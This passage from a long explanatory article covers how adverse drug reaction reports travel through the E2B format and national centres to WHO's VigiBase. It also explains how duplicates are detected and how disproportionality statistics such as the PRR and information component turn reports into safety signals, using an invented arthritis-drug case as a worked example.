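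The company sends an **amendment** to correct its own typing error, giving a reason and leaving the date of the most recent information unchanged. R2 had no amendments. In both versions, a sender can also cancel a case, which ICH calls **nullification**. The company would do this if the doctor called back to say he had mixed up two patients and the woman had never taken the tablets. The cancellation includes the original case number so every recipient can tell which case to disregard.

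### What the receiver checks

After every message, the receiver's system returns an **acknowledgement**, which covers the batch as a whole and then each case in it. For each case, it shows either that the system could read it or what went wrong (ICH 2025, an earlier set of training slides). In Japan this takes a few seconds. The sender has to match the acknowledgements against what it sent, because the regulator will not have any case that its system rejected.

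A positive acknowledgement means that the file obeys the rules. The software can check that the compulsory fields are filled in, that dates are not in the future, and that the codes are of the permitted kind. It cannot check whether the woman exists, whether her doctor read the blood test correctly or whether she took the tablets, so a report about an invented patient would pass if its entries followed the rules.

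This limit follows from E2B's purpose, which is to carry claims from one database to another, so a fourth revision could not remove it. Its guide also leaves quality control out of scope. The format does preserve who made each claim and whether a health professional confirmed the reaction, which helps the people who have to judge the report.

### Core fields and national variants

Companies and regulators that use R3 don't all use exactly the same message. The guide sets out a core of fields and discourages requests for extra local ones. But laws differ, and ICH could not fit every legal requirement into the core, so it expects each regulator to publish a regional guide that doesn't contradict the core or the other regions.

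The American regional guide, a technical document from FDA (2024), adds fields that the ICH guide does not cover. The European Union also adds fields and code lists, and it makes some of ICH's optional fields compulsory, so a message that is valid under the core rules may fail there. Japan has its own fields, known as J elements, which industry asked for so that companies could enter in structured fields what they had been writing into the narrative. Regional guides also cover practical matters such as encryption, accepted attachment types and what to do when the system breaks down.

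A company that sells worldwide has to build all these rules into its software and test it with each regulator. This is less work than using a different form for every country, since the woman's age, reaction and drug go into the same fields everywhere. But a common standard needs constant upkeep. In Japan, about 80 people from the pharmaceutical industry's association helped write a handbook on filling in the fields. The handbook, which companies and software suppliers call the Green Book, has gone through three editions for R3 alone.

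### Twenty-nine years of versions

ICH endorsed the first E2B guideline on 17 July 1997. It revised the text in 2000 and published the new version in early 2001, along with a technical specification for the electronic file. In 2005 it renamed this version R2 without changing the content. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, started with this version in December 2001, and the EU made electronic reporting in that format compulsory in 2005.

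The third revision took much longer. In 2006 ICH decided to develop it with international standards bodies so that the message would work with other health software. ISO published the underlying standard in November 2011, ICH's members agreed on the guide a year later, and the guide came out in 2013. Regulators then had to switch to the new version.

| Regulator | Began accepting R3 | Stopped accepting R2 | Years from R3's publication to the end of R2 |
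|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2016 | After March 2019 | About 6 |
| European Union | November 2017 | June 2022 | About 9 |
| United States, medicines on sale | January 2024 | After September 2026 | About 13 |

The Japanese regulator, which published its regional guide in 2013, kept the raw reports in each format in separate databases and converted them into a third so that staff could search everything at once. European regulators set their final date using a survey in 2018 and 2019 of whether companies would be ready. Part of the delay was practical, because companies had to rebuild or upgrade their safety databases and regulators had to adapt analysis tools that depended on the old structure. Converting old data carried its own risk, since ICH warns that conversion affects data quality.

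In the United States, the FDA's vaccine system has accepted R3 reports since 2015. For other medicines, the FDA gives a starting date of 16 January 2024, although ICH's slides put it in March. Companies originally had until 1 April 2026 to switch from R2. The FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), published on 6 April, moved the deadline to 1 October and let companies keep using R2 until then. The new date appears to have held, since the FDA's page on electronic submissions gives 1 October as the start of the requirement and lists no further extension.

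The change of date did not affect two groups. Companies without E2B software can still type their cases into an FDA web form. Sponsors of clinical trials who send reports from database to database had to use R3 from 1 April, as planned. Before that, the FDA received trial reports in the format for application dossiers, according to *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format* (Eglovitch, 2026).

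R3 is still changing. RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ICH updated the guide's code lists to match its revised guideline on safety data after approval. The FDA now accepts new codes for reports from market research, digital platforms and patient support programmes, the kind of programme in which Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports had accumulated.

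Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala centre, write that VigiBase still stores reports according to R2, although the software the centre supplies to around 100 national authorities uses R3. R2 cannot record why a piece of information is missing, and it allows only one judgement of seriousness for a whole case. Unless Uppsala keeps those details somewhere else, a national centre may be able to see that nobody asked the woman's doctor for a batch number, while a researcher looking at her case in VigiBase would see only a blank.

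## From the national centre to VigiBase

The company that reported the Irish woman's jaundice cannot file her case in VigiBase. The national centre is responsible for sending reports to Uppsala, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Sharing pharmacovigilance data in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, a fact sheet for members. The company is legally required to report only to the regulators. How her report gets from the regulators to Uppsala depends on where she lives.

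### Routes to Uppsala

In the European Union, the company sends her report to EudraVigilance. EMA says the system then forwards it to the authority in her own country. EMA also passes the report to Uppsala on behalf of all the member states. According to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*, the agency has done this regularly since 2017 because an EU regulation requires it to make every report of a suspected reaction in the EU promptly available to WHO. Applied Clinical Trials' *Revised EudraVigilance access policy is adopted by EMA Management Board* reported that EMA's agreement with WHO provided for daily electronic transfers.

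The transfer covers only reactions that happened in Europe. EudraVigilance holds many others, because companies must also send it serious cases from outside Europe. If EMA forwarded those too, Uppsala would receive a Canadian patient's case from both Canada and EMA.

If the woman lived in Ohio, the company would report to the FDA. For years the FDA kept reports about medicines in a database called FAERS and reports about vaccines in another, VAERS, which it runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On 11 March 2026 it launched a larger platform, AEMS, which is absorbing FAERS, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a commercial guide to the data. According to the FDA's announcement, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, the agency previously handled about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. VigiBase takes in the public versions of FAERS and VAERS, according to Uppsala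 Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches*, which predates AEMS.

Uppsala supplies reporting software called VigiFlow to the many countries that have never built their own database. If the woman lived in one of these countries, her doctor might send a paper form to the national centre, whose staff would type it into VigiFlow and share it with VigiBase. According to the fact sheet, countries with their own systems can send files through a direct link between computers, as encrypted e-mail attachments, or on a CD by post.

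### What a country must do to join

Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Joining the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring (PIDM)* (2021) describes the programme as a forum for WHO's member states and their territories. An applicant must have a national centre, understand spontaneous reporting (collecting reports that doctors and patients send in unprompted), and show that it can produce usable reports. Belize recently joined as an associate member, the stage before full membership, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Uppsala pharmacovigilance program membership*. It had to demonstrate the main elements of a monitoring system to WHO and be able to submit a certain number of good reports.

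The programme asks member countries to send their reports at least once a quarter, and preferably more often. The reports must be in a format compatible with E2B. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* describes these as obligations but lists no penalty for countries that ignore them, and no treaty imposes sanctions. A government that withholds reports risks embarrassment at most, whereas the EU can heavily fine a drug company for doing so.

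Countries send reports mainly because they get something in return. Members can search the whole of VigiBase, hear informally about possible dangers before anyone publishes them, and get software, training and advice. This exchange is good for a country with few specialists. Its value is less obvious for a country that already has a large database and hundreds of analysts, and the programme has no other way to get such a country to report.

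Some members seem to send no reports to VigiBase. WHO's *Networks* puts membership at over 170 countries and territories, and Uppsala Monitoring Centre now puts it at over 180, but the reports in VigiBase come from just over 160 countries. Associate members that have not yet started reporting may account for part of the gap.

### What Uppsala receives, and who can see it

National centres anonymise reports before sending them to VigiBase, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018). VigiBase used to hold patients' initials, but Barrett and colleagues note that these are no longer available. They also note that national centres often know much more about a case than the Uppsala Monitoring Centre does.

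Uppsala then withholds more from outsiders than from members.

| Who | How they get access | What they see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centres | VigiLyze, Uppsala's search and analysis tool | The full data in VigiBase | Free |
| Companies, universities, contract researchers | A search that Uppsala's staff run on request | Coded data by age group and region, without narratives, medical history or test results | A fee, lower for non-profit bodies |
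| The public | VigiAccess, a website open since 2015 | Summary figures | Free |

Uppsala gives age groups and regions, rather than ages and countries, because of data protection law and agreements among the members. In the Irish woman's case, a company that bought a search would learn that a middle-aged European woman had jaundice after taking its drug, but not that her hepatitis tests were negative, which made her doctor suspect the tablets. The company that first reported her case has its own file, but it cannot read the narratives of cases that reached VigiBase by other routes. To check whether a pattern is real, a company therefore depends on regulators to examine the cases.

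EMA also divides its users into classes. Under its *Access to EudraVigilance data*, patients and doctors can see a restricted set of details, along with advice that patients should not change their medication without asking a health professional.

### A foundation that sells a dictionary

The division of work that WHO and Sweden agreed on in 1978 is still in place. The non-profit foundation that runs VigiBase now has about 200 staff.

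The centre still funds itself by selling products and services, above all the WHODrug dictionary, according to *Safety Monitoring of Medicines and Vaccines*, a World Bank review of the programme by Wang, Figueras and colleagues (2022). The review repeats the centre's view that this secures its scientific independence. It does make the centre independent of governments, since there is no government grant to lose, but many of its customers are drug companies whose products it monitors for dangers.

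The conflict is probably milder than it sounds. A company needs the dictionary to code its own data and, in some countries such as Brazil, to meet the regulator's requirements. It would need the dictionary just as much after Uppsala had raised an alarm about one of its drugs. National centres get the dictionary free for non-commercial use, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Subscription types*, so sales to industry in effect pay for poorer countries to take part. The bigger risk to the centre is that regulators and companies could move to another dictionary, and the database would lose its main source of money.

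### 42 million reports

*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares VigiBase with FAERS, VAERS and JADER, the Japanese database. It reports that VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, or 39.5 million after duplicates were removed. Barrett and colleagues give 44 million for January 2026. VigiBase now gains about 300,000 reports a month, too few to explain the difference, so the two counts probably include different things.

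Most of these reports are recent. In *Global Pharmacovigilance*, a Russian study of VigiBase, Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues (2026) counted 2.1 million reports for 2017 and 3.5 million for 2025, excluding duplicates. In between, the number jumped to 5.4 million in 2021, when countries were vaccinating against COVID-19 and monitoring the vaccines closely. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 13.9% of reports in VigiBase concern a COVID-19 vaccine, and excluded these when comparing regions.

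Of the remaining reports, 43.7% come from the Americas, 26.7% from WHO's European region and 21.1% from the Western Pacific, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. South-East Asia supplies 4.1%, the Eastern Mediterranean 2.9% and Africa 1.6%. The Western Pacific's share rose from 11.7% before 2015 to 26.4% afterwards.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre states that the programme covers about 99% of the world's population. That figure counts everyone living in a member country, so it is misleading about where reports come from. WHO's African region has roughly one in seven of the world's people, but its share of the reports is only about a ninth of its share of the population. If a medicine for a tropical disease harms 1 patient in 10,000, and nearly all its users live in countries that send few reports, VigiBase may contain no reports of the harm. The same harm from an arthritis drug sold in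 America and Europe would be much more likely to show up. Vaccine monitoring is a partial exception, because vaccines rose from 6.9% of the products in African reports before 2015 to 34% afterwards as immunisation programmes joined in.

Countries also differ in who writes the reports. In Japan's database, doctors wrote 70.5% of the reports and patients or other consumers 7.4%. In the American database, consumers wrote 53.4% and lawyers 2.5%. Asscher's 1993 warning against adding up reports from different countries still largely applies.

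Many of the reports lack detail. Uppsala scores each one for completeness, and a fully documented report scores 1. The median is 0.35 for reports since 2015, up from 0.32 for earlier ones. About a quarter of the reports that don't involve a COVID-19 vaccine omit the patient's age, and only 5.8% give their weight, which matters for judging whether the dose was too high.

### When one patient becomes several reports

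Suppose the Irish woman's doctor had written to the Irish authority as well as telephoning the company. Two reports would enter the system, and a researcher might count two injured women. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Two people may report the same patient, one person may report to more than one organisation, or the receiving system may not connect new information about a case with the original report. Journal articles are especially likely to produce duplicates because so many organisations screen them. VigiBase collects reports from databases that already overlap, so it receives their duplicates and creates new ones.

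A duplicate report can be seriously misleading because rare reactions generate few reports. If four reports of liver failure prompt Uppsala's staff to investigate a drug, but three describe the same man, the staff will waste time on a coincidence.

The simplest way to find duplicates is to match the earlier case numbers in an E2B message, but Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs of reports this way. For the rest, Uppsala uses a program called vigiMatch, which compares the contents of two reports and estimates whether they describe the same patient.

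The program calculates how much more likely a given match is if the two reports describe one patient than if they describe two. Suppose a drug appears in 1 report in 10,000, and two reports about the same patient agree on the drug 90% of the time. The chance that both reports name this drug is 0.9 × 1/10,000 if they describe one patient and 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 if they are unrelated, a ratio of 9,000. For paracetamol, which appears in about 1 report in 40, the ratio is only 36. A match on a rare drug is therefore much stronger evidence of a duplicate than a match on paracetamol.

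The program does the same for age, sex, reactions and the date the reaction began, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios. A mismatch lowers the total, and a blank field leaves it unchanged. The program flags the pair if the total is above a certain threshold. If the Irish doctor's two reports agreed on the new arthritis drug, the woman's age and 2 March as the starting date, but one listed jaundice and the other liver injury, the total would probably still be high. The penalty for mismatched reactions is small because different people often code the same reaction differently.

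A database of 42.4 million reports contains about 900 trillion pairs. Uppsala's system compares roughly a billion pairs a second, so comparing them all would take about ten days. To save time, it compares only pairs that share at least one drug and at least one broad class of reaction, such as liver disorders.

The older version, which Uppsala has used for more than a decade, judges how rare a drug is from worldwide figures. This has worked badly for countries that use different medicines from the rest of the world. A malaria drug may be rare globally but common in one African country, where two unrelated patients could easily both be taking it. Barrett and colleagues tested the program on an African country with 19,042 reports, and it would have discarded about 5,700 (30%) of them. A doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no real duplicates, so the program was discarding real reports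 from the region that supplies the fewest.

The successor that Barrett and colleagues built uses each country's own figures, reads dates in the narrative and treats vaccines separately. In the same country it would remove fewer than 300 reports, and 6 of the 15 pairs that the doctor checked were real duplicates. Across the whole database, 54 of 100 flagged pairs of drug reports were real duplicates, compared with 41 for the old program. For vaccine reports, 92 of 100 flagged pairs were real. In tests on lists of duplicates from regulators and Uppsala, the new program found 40% to 86% of the drug duplicates, depending on the list, while the old one found 24% to 53%.

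So even the better program is wrong about nearly half the pairs of drug reports it flags, and it misses many real duplicates. This is partly because of privacy. Barrett and colleagues point out that even a person reading both reports could not recognise some confirmed duplicates from the details in VigiBase. National centres had confirmed these duplicates. Initials would help, but Uppsala no longer has them.

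Any count of VigiBase "without duplicates" is an estimate that depends on the method. Panajotovikj and Mestres treated two reports as the same if they agreed on every field compared, or differed by one small detail in certain fields. This removed 2.9 million reports, or 6.8%. In December 2022, Uppsala's own duplicate flags covered 667,322 of 33.2 million reports, or 2%, according to *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study of two cancer drugs. EudraVigilance also has several reports for some patients, though many of the extra reports are updates to a known case. EMA counts over 31.2 million reports there, covering nearly 17.9 million cases.

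Panajotovikj and Mestres used the same matching to measure the overlap between databases. They found about 11.1 million reports in both VigiBase and FAERS, or 54.7% of FAERS reports after removing duplicates within FAERS. More than half of VAERS reports are also in VigiBase. But 92.4% of the Japanese reports matched nothing in the other three databases, although Japan has belonged to the programme for decades. Some Japanese reports may never have reached Uppsala, but the matching may also fail when two databases record the same patient differently. If the matching missed Japanese reports for this reason, the true overlap between VigiBase and FAERS could also be larger than 54.7%.

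### After the United States left WHO

On 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The United States, which had paid for the monitoring programme's pilot and housed it in Virginia, had stopped funding WHO and recalled its staff from the organization. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that the health department would work with WHO only to finish the withdrawal.

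It is unclear whether American reports still reach VigiBase. The programme is a forum for WHO's member states, and a department that has limited its contact with WHO to what withdrawal requires seems unlikely to be sending data to a WHO programme every quarter. But the Uppsala centre is a Swedish foundation rather than a WHO office, and VigiBase has been taking in the public American datasets, which anyone can download. As long as the FDA keeps publishing them, Uppsala could keep collecting American reports even if the US government no longer sent them.

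The evidence published since January does not settle the matter. In an October 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues name the FDA among the programme members that gave them lists of confirmed duplicates, but they do not say when, and they used a copy of VigiBase from January 2023. The comparison by Panajotovikj and Mestres stops three weeks before the withdrawal. Repeating it with data to the end of 2026 and counting the new reports that appear in both databases would give a fairly good answer.

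If the United States stopped sending reports, VigiBase would lose about a million a year. The loss would be most serious for new medicines, since companies often launch them in the United States first. The United States supplied about 3.2 million reports in 2017–2019 and 3.0 million in 2023–2025. Romanov and colleagues found that its share fell from 43.8% to 29.3% between those periods, mainly because other countries sent more reports and the total grew from 7.4 million to 10.3 million.

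Europe could not easily fill the gap. Companies that sell a drug in both Europe and the United States must report serious American cases to EudraVigilance, so EMA will keep receiving many of them. But EMA sends Uppsala only reports of reactions that happened in Europe, so the American cases would stay in EMA's database unless EMA and WHO changed the terms of the transfer.

The US withdrawal is the first real test of a link that depends on goodwill. An EU government that fell out with WHO could not by itself stop its country's reports from going to Uppsala, because EU law requires EMA to send them, but the United States could leave by its own decision without breaking any rule of the programme. If anything now keeps American reports available to Uppsala, it is the FDA's habit of publishing its data. The public FAERS files lack the narratives, however, so for medicines other than vaccines Uppsala's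 experts could count American cases but would know less about each patient.

If its membership has lapsed, the United States has also lost access to VigiLyze and to the informal warnings that members exchange. American law still requires companies with American approvals to send the FDA serious and unexpected foreign cases. But those reports would not cover injuries from medicines that no company sells in the United States, including a drug that an American company is about to bring to market there after years of use abroad.

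## How a warning is drawn from many reports

Whichever route the Irish woman's report takes, it joins more than 40 million others in VigiBase. Uppsala's staff then have to work out whether the arthritis drug is injuring people's livers or her jaundice is a coincidence.

The natural measure of risk would be the number of patients whose livers failed divided by the number who took the drug. VigiBase contains neither number. Its count of liver failures is too low because doctors report only some of them. It also cannot count everyone who took the drug, because nobody reports the patients who stayed well, and Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns that information on the worldwide use of a medicine can be limited.

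Companies estimate exposure to their drugs in their periodic reports. But *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) warns that the estimate and the count of cases come from different sources, which can add further distortions.

### Comparing reports with other reports

The reports don't show how many people took a drug, so analysts use **disproportionality analysis**. They compare the share of one drug's reports that name a particular reaction with the share among reports about all other drugs.

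Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug and 1,000,000 about other drugs:

| | Reports naming liver failure | Reports naming only other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure appears in 2% of the arthritis drug's reports and 0.2% of the rest. Dividing one share by the other gives the **proportional reporting ratio**:

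(20 / 1,000) ÷ (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 10

This means that liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of the drug's reports as it does of other drugs' reports, not that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

Comparing shares cancels out many differences in reporting habits. If doctors were half as likely to report anything about this drug, the database would hold 10 reports of liver failure out of 500, and the share would still be 2%. Norén (2005) pointed out in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* that this comparison can allow for the severity of a reaction or a drug's time on the market. But the method needs every report to name a product and a reaction from a common list, which may be difficult for reports about AI.

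The disadvantage is that a drug's other side effects change the result. If the tablets also caused nausea and doctors sent in 4,000 more reports about the nausea, liver failure would appear in 20 reports out of 5,000, or 0.4%. The ratio would fall from 10 to 2, even though the drug would be just as dangerous to the liver.

Uppsala uses a related measure, the **information component** (IC), which compares the observed number of reports, O, with an expected number, E. The expected number is what the database would contain if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other:

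E = (reports on the drug × reports on the reaction) / all reports

In the example, E is 1,000 × 2,020 / 1,001,000, or about 2.02. The formula, as given in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, is:

IC = log₂ [(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

With 20 reports observed and 2.02 expected, this is log₂ (20.5 / 2.52), or about 3. Each increase of 1 is a doubling, so 0 means as many reports as expected and 3 means about eight times as many.

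Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers keeps very small counts from producing very large ratios. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a single report where the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, even though the one report may be due to chance. With 0.5 added to each number, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. This adjustment matters in practice because most pairs are rare. Norén counted about 600,000 combinations of drug and reaction in the WHO database in 2005, and half of them had two reports or fewer.

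### Where analysts draw the line

Uppsala has screened its database with the information component since 1998. The software flags a pair when the lower end of the 95% interval around the IC is above 0, in other words when chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the excess. An approximate formula for that lower end is:

IC − 3.3 / √(O + 0.5) − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

For the arthritis drug it comes to about 2.3, well above the threshold. Under this formula no pair can pass with only one or two reports, even if the expected number is almost zero. The computer would therefore never flag the Irish woman's report and one other like it on their own, however suspicious they looked to a doctor.

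Analysts who use the proportional reporting ratio often require a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and in the example it is about 150. These thresholds appear in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian specialists and a colleague in Uppsala. Panajotovikj and Mestres required five reports instead of three.

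Regulators also use different statistics. According to slides from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, EudraVigilance and the Dutch national centre use an odds ratio, while the MHRA and the American regulator use another measure that adjusts for small counts. Two agencies could therefore flag different drug-reaction pairs from the same reports.

Lowering the threshold catches more real injuries but also sends staff after more coincidences. Norén thought missing a real problem was the worse mistake, because doctors never review a drug-reaction pair that the computer doesn't flag. But false leads take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones. The interval around the IC accounts only for chance, not for bias in the reports.

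### From a flag to a signal

A pair that passes the threshold becomes a signal only after somebody checks that the suspected reaction is new, usually by looking at the official product information. Labels complicate this check because they differ between countries and, as the Italian-led review notes, even between a generic and the original brand. Some labels also list reactions as a precaution, without evidence that the drug causes them.

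Then a medical reviewer reads the cases. **Causality assessment** means judging how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction, first in each patient and then across the group. The usual grades include "certain", "probable" and "possible". According to Qinecsa's *PV Glossary*, a software vendor's list of terms, a case is "certain" only if the timing fits and no other disease, drug or chemical could explain what happened, and "probable" only if no other explanation is equally plausible. The Irish woman's doctor chose "probable" and the company chose "possible", and both opinions are in her report. There is no gold standard for deciding which is right, so the reviewer will want to know the reasons for each.

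Suppose the reviewer goes through the 20 reports of liver failure. Two describe the same man, because the software missed a duplicate. Five patients had viral hepatitis and another five had taken an overdose of paracetamol, which leaves nine with no obvious alternative cause. The reviewer can't replace 20 with 9 in the formula, because nobody has screened the 2,000 reports about other drugs in the same way, and many of those patients will also have had hepatitis. Instead, the reviewer examines the nine cases themselves, checking whether the livers failed after a similar interval, whether they recovered when the patients stopped the tablets, and whether the reports come from different doctors in different countries, who are unlikely to have influenced each other.

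A few good reports can outweigh the statistics. In 2009 Uppsala's staff identified a signal linking montelukast, an asthma drug, to photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of their 16 cases, which came from eight countries. Four patients recovered when they stopped taking it, and the reaction returned in two of them when they started again. Fusaroli and colleagues repeated the calculation with reports up to the end of 2024 and found 31 reports of the pair, fewer than the 37 expected, so an automated search for excess reports alone would have missed it. They conclude that nobody should dismiss a signal solely because the numbers are unremarkable.

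Once Uppsala's reviewers are satisfied, they tell the national centres. If Uppsala's case depends on nine reports and three came from Ireland, for example, the Irish centre may be able to check its fuller files to see whether those three patients drank heavily. Members can also screen reports and carry out their own assessments with Uppsala's search tool, VigiLyze.

Each regulator then makes its own decision. Regulators seldom act on disproportionality alone, so their decisions usually depend on the quality of the cases and any supporting studies.

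### What distorts the counts

The largest gap in the data is reactions that nobody reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

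Multiplying the number of reports to account for unreported cases doesn't give a reliable rate, because the share that goes unreported varies widely and nobody knows what it is for a given drug. Twenty reports stand for about 110 patients if 82% of cases go unreported, about 330 if 94% do, and about 1,000 if 98% do. Even dramatic illnesses can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Doctors and others had reported 4% of them.

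*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) links underreporting to what professionals know and think about reporting. If that is right, training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) found that a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports, although it rates the certainty of this evidence as low. More reports are welcome, but a rise after a training campaign does not mean that medicines in that country have become more dangerous.

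Under-reporting distorts disproportionality least when it affects every reaction to a drug equally. Publicity is more troublesome because it affects one drug-reaction pair at a time. By the end of 1998, VigiBase held only one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with autism. A fraudulent paper published that year, since retracted, claimed that the vaccine caused autism, and the press reported the claim. Fusaroli and colleagues count 42 reports in 1999, against an expected 0.4. That gives an information component between 5 and 6, far higher than the invented arthritis drug's, although the vaccine does not cause autism. The publicity also raised the figures for autism with other vaccines.

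Lawsuits can have the same effect. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, in patients who took the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 would be expected. But 95% of these reports list the same seven complaints, a combination that appears only six other times in the database. Most of them arrived in 2018 and 2019, and Fusaroli and colleagues think they probably came from a single court case. Without them, there are 67 reports, fewer than the expected 97.

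A flood of reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another, an effect called **masking**. Suppose a lawsuit over some other medicine adds 10,000 reports of liver failure to the invented database. Liver failure now appears in 12,000 of 1,010,000 reports about other drugs, or 1.2%. The arthritis drug still has 20 cases in 1,000 reports, but its proportional reporting ratio falls from 10 to 1.7 and the lower end of its IC interval drops just below 0, so neither test flags it any more.

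Something similar happened with venlafaxine, an antidepressant that has more reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, than expected. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are a well-known cause of the same condition and account for 43% of its reports in VigiBase. With the statin reports included, the excess for venlafaxine shows up only from 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, it was visible in 2003. This correction is easy once the dominant drug is known, but a screening program has to handle thousands of reactions, each of which may have a different dominant drug.

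Patients' illnesses and other medicines can also distort the comparison. VigiBase has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel) with insulin, where 114 would be expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are 81 strokes with insulin against an expected 166, so the excess disappears. The arthritis drug's figures may have a similar problem. People with painful joints take a lot of paracetamol, so an analyst would want to repeat the comparison without the reports that mention it.

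The choice of code can also affect whether a drug passes Uppsala's threshold. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, has 3 reports under the exact term "respiratory tract infection", against an expected 2. If an analyst includes pneumonia, sinusitis and related terms, it has 109 reports against an expected 83, which is enough to pass.

Analysts can correct for some of this by splitting reports by age, sex or country, but a careless split can create a new error. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that can damage the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. If the analyst keeps only serious reports, the excess disappears, with 261 reports against an expected 291. Patients on the drug are frail, so a larger share of their reports count as serious than for other drugs. The drug therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining reports, which raises the expected number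 of heart failures.

### What the reports can establish

These distortions explain why Uppsala tells users that VigiBase is suitable for generating hypotheses but not for testing them. Fusaroli and colleagues stress that disproportionality is not a measure of relative risk, even after careful adjustment. A drug with an IC of 3 is not necessarily more dangerous than one with an IC of 1, and a drug with no excess reports isn't necessarily safe. The figures don't measure what share of patients will be harmed, so a doctor can't use them to decide whether the arthritis tablets are worth the risk for the next patient.

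The reports are still useful because they can reveal a reaction that nobody suspected, and they describe the patients, the timing and the recovery well enough to suggest what to study next. Occasionally the cases alone are persuasive, as when a reaction stops after a patient comes off the drug and returns when they take it again. Measuring how common the harm is requires data that also include people who took the drug and stayed well. Tan and colleagues mention the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which searches health insurance claims. A claims database might show how many people filled a prescription for the arthritis drug and how many of them were later treated for liver failure, whether or not a doctor reported it.

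### A signal about an old antibiotic

A drug's overall totals can hide a risk to one group of patients. Across all ages, VigiBase has 297 reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, fewer than the 350 expected. Researchers testing a method of screening the database by patient group nevertheless identified a signal in the elderly. In figures to the end of 2024, there are 58 reports against an expected 34 in patients aged 75 to about 85, and 31 against an expected 13 in older patients. Younger patients without severe liver disease have no known risk of this kind, so their many reports of other reactions had diluted the excess among the elderly.

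The product information for ceftriaxone now lists hepatitis, so regulators may have acted on the signal. But companies and national regulators also screen reports, and they could have noticed the problem independently. The record is clearer for the antibiotic erythromycin estolate, because Venulet's table gives dates for both the signal and the national centres' follow-up.

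## How long the chain takes from harm to warning

According to Venulet's dates for erythromycin estolate, national centres followed up in November 1973, eight months after the signal in March. The dates don't show how long patients had been developing jaundice before the Uppsala centre's predecessor noticed. A warning can be delayed at five stages, each controlled by different people.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who controls the time |
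|---|---|---|
| Harm to recognition | Somebody suspects the medicine | Patients and doctors |
| Recognition to regulator | The doctor tells the company or an authority, and the company sends its report | Doctors, then the company |
| Regulator to Uppsala | The national centre checks the report and shares it with VigiBase | National centres |
| Accumulation to signal | Enough similar reports arrive, and a reviewer reads them | Nobody in particular |
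| Signal to action | A regulator assesses the evidence and warns doctors, changes the label or withdraws the drug | Regulators |

The 15-day rule limits only the company's part of the second stage. The Irish woman's case moved quickly through the first two stages because her doctor phoned the company the day after her skin turned yellow. Reports about real patients usually take months to get through those stages.

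### Late reports from companies

Companies send most reports to the FDA within the 15-day limit. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined manufacturers' reports in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 of more than 1.6 million reports, or 9.94%, were late. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late, and Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may spend longer verifying a death, although the regulation gives them no extra time for this.

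These figures cover only reports that the FDA eventually received. They also don't show whether the reports that arrived on time were honest, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. But if nine in ten reports arrive on time, enforcing the deadline more strictly would do little to speed up warnings.

### Six drugs in American data

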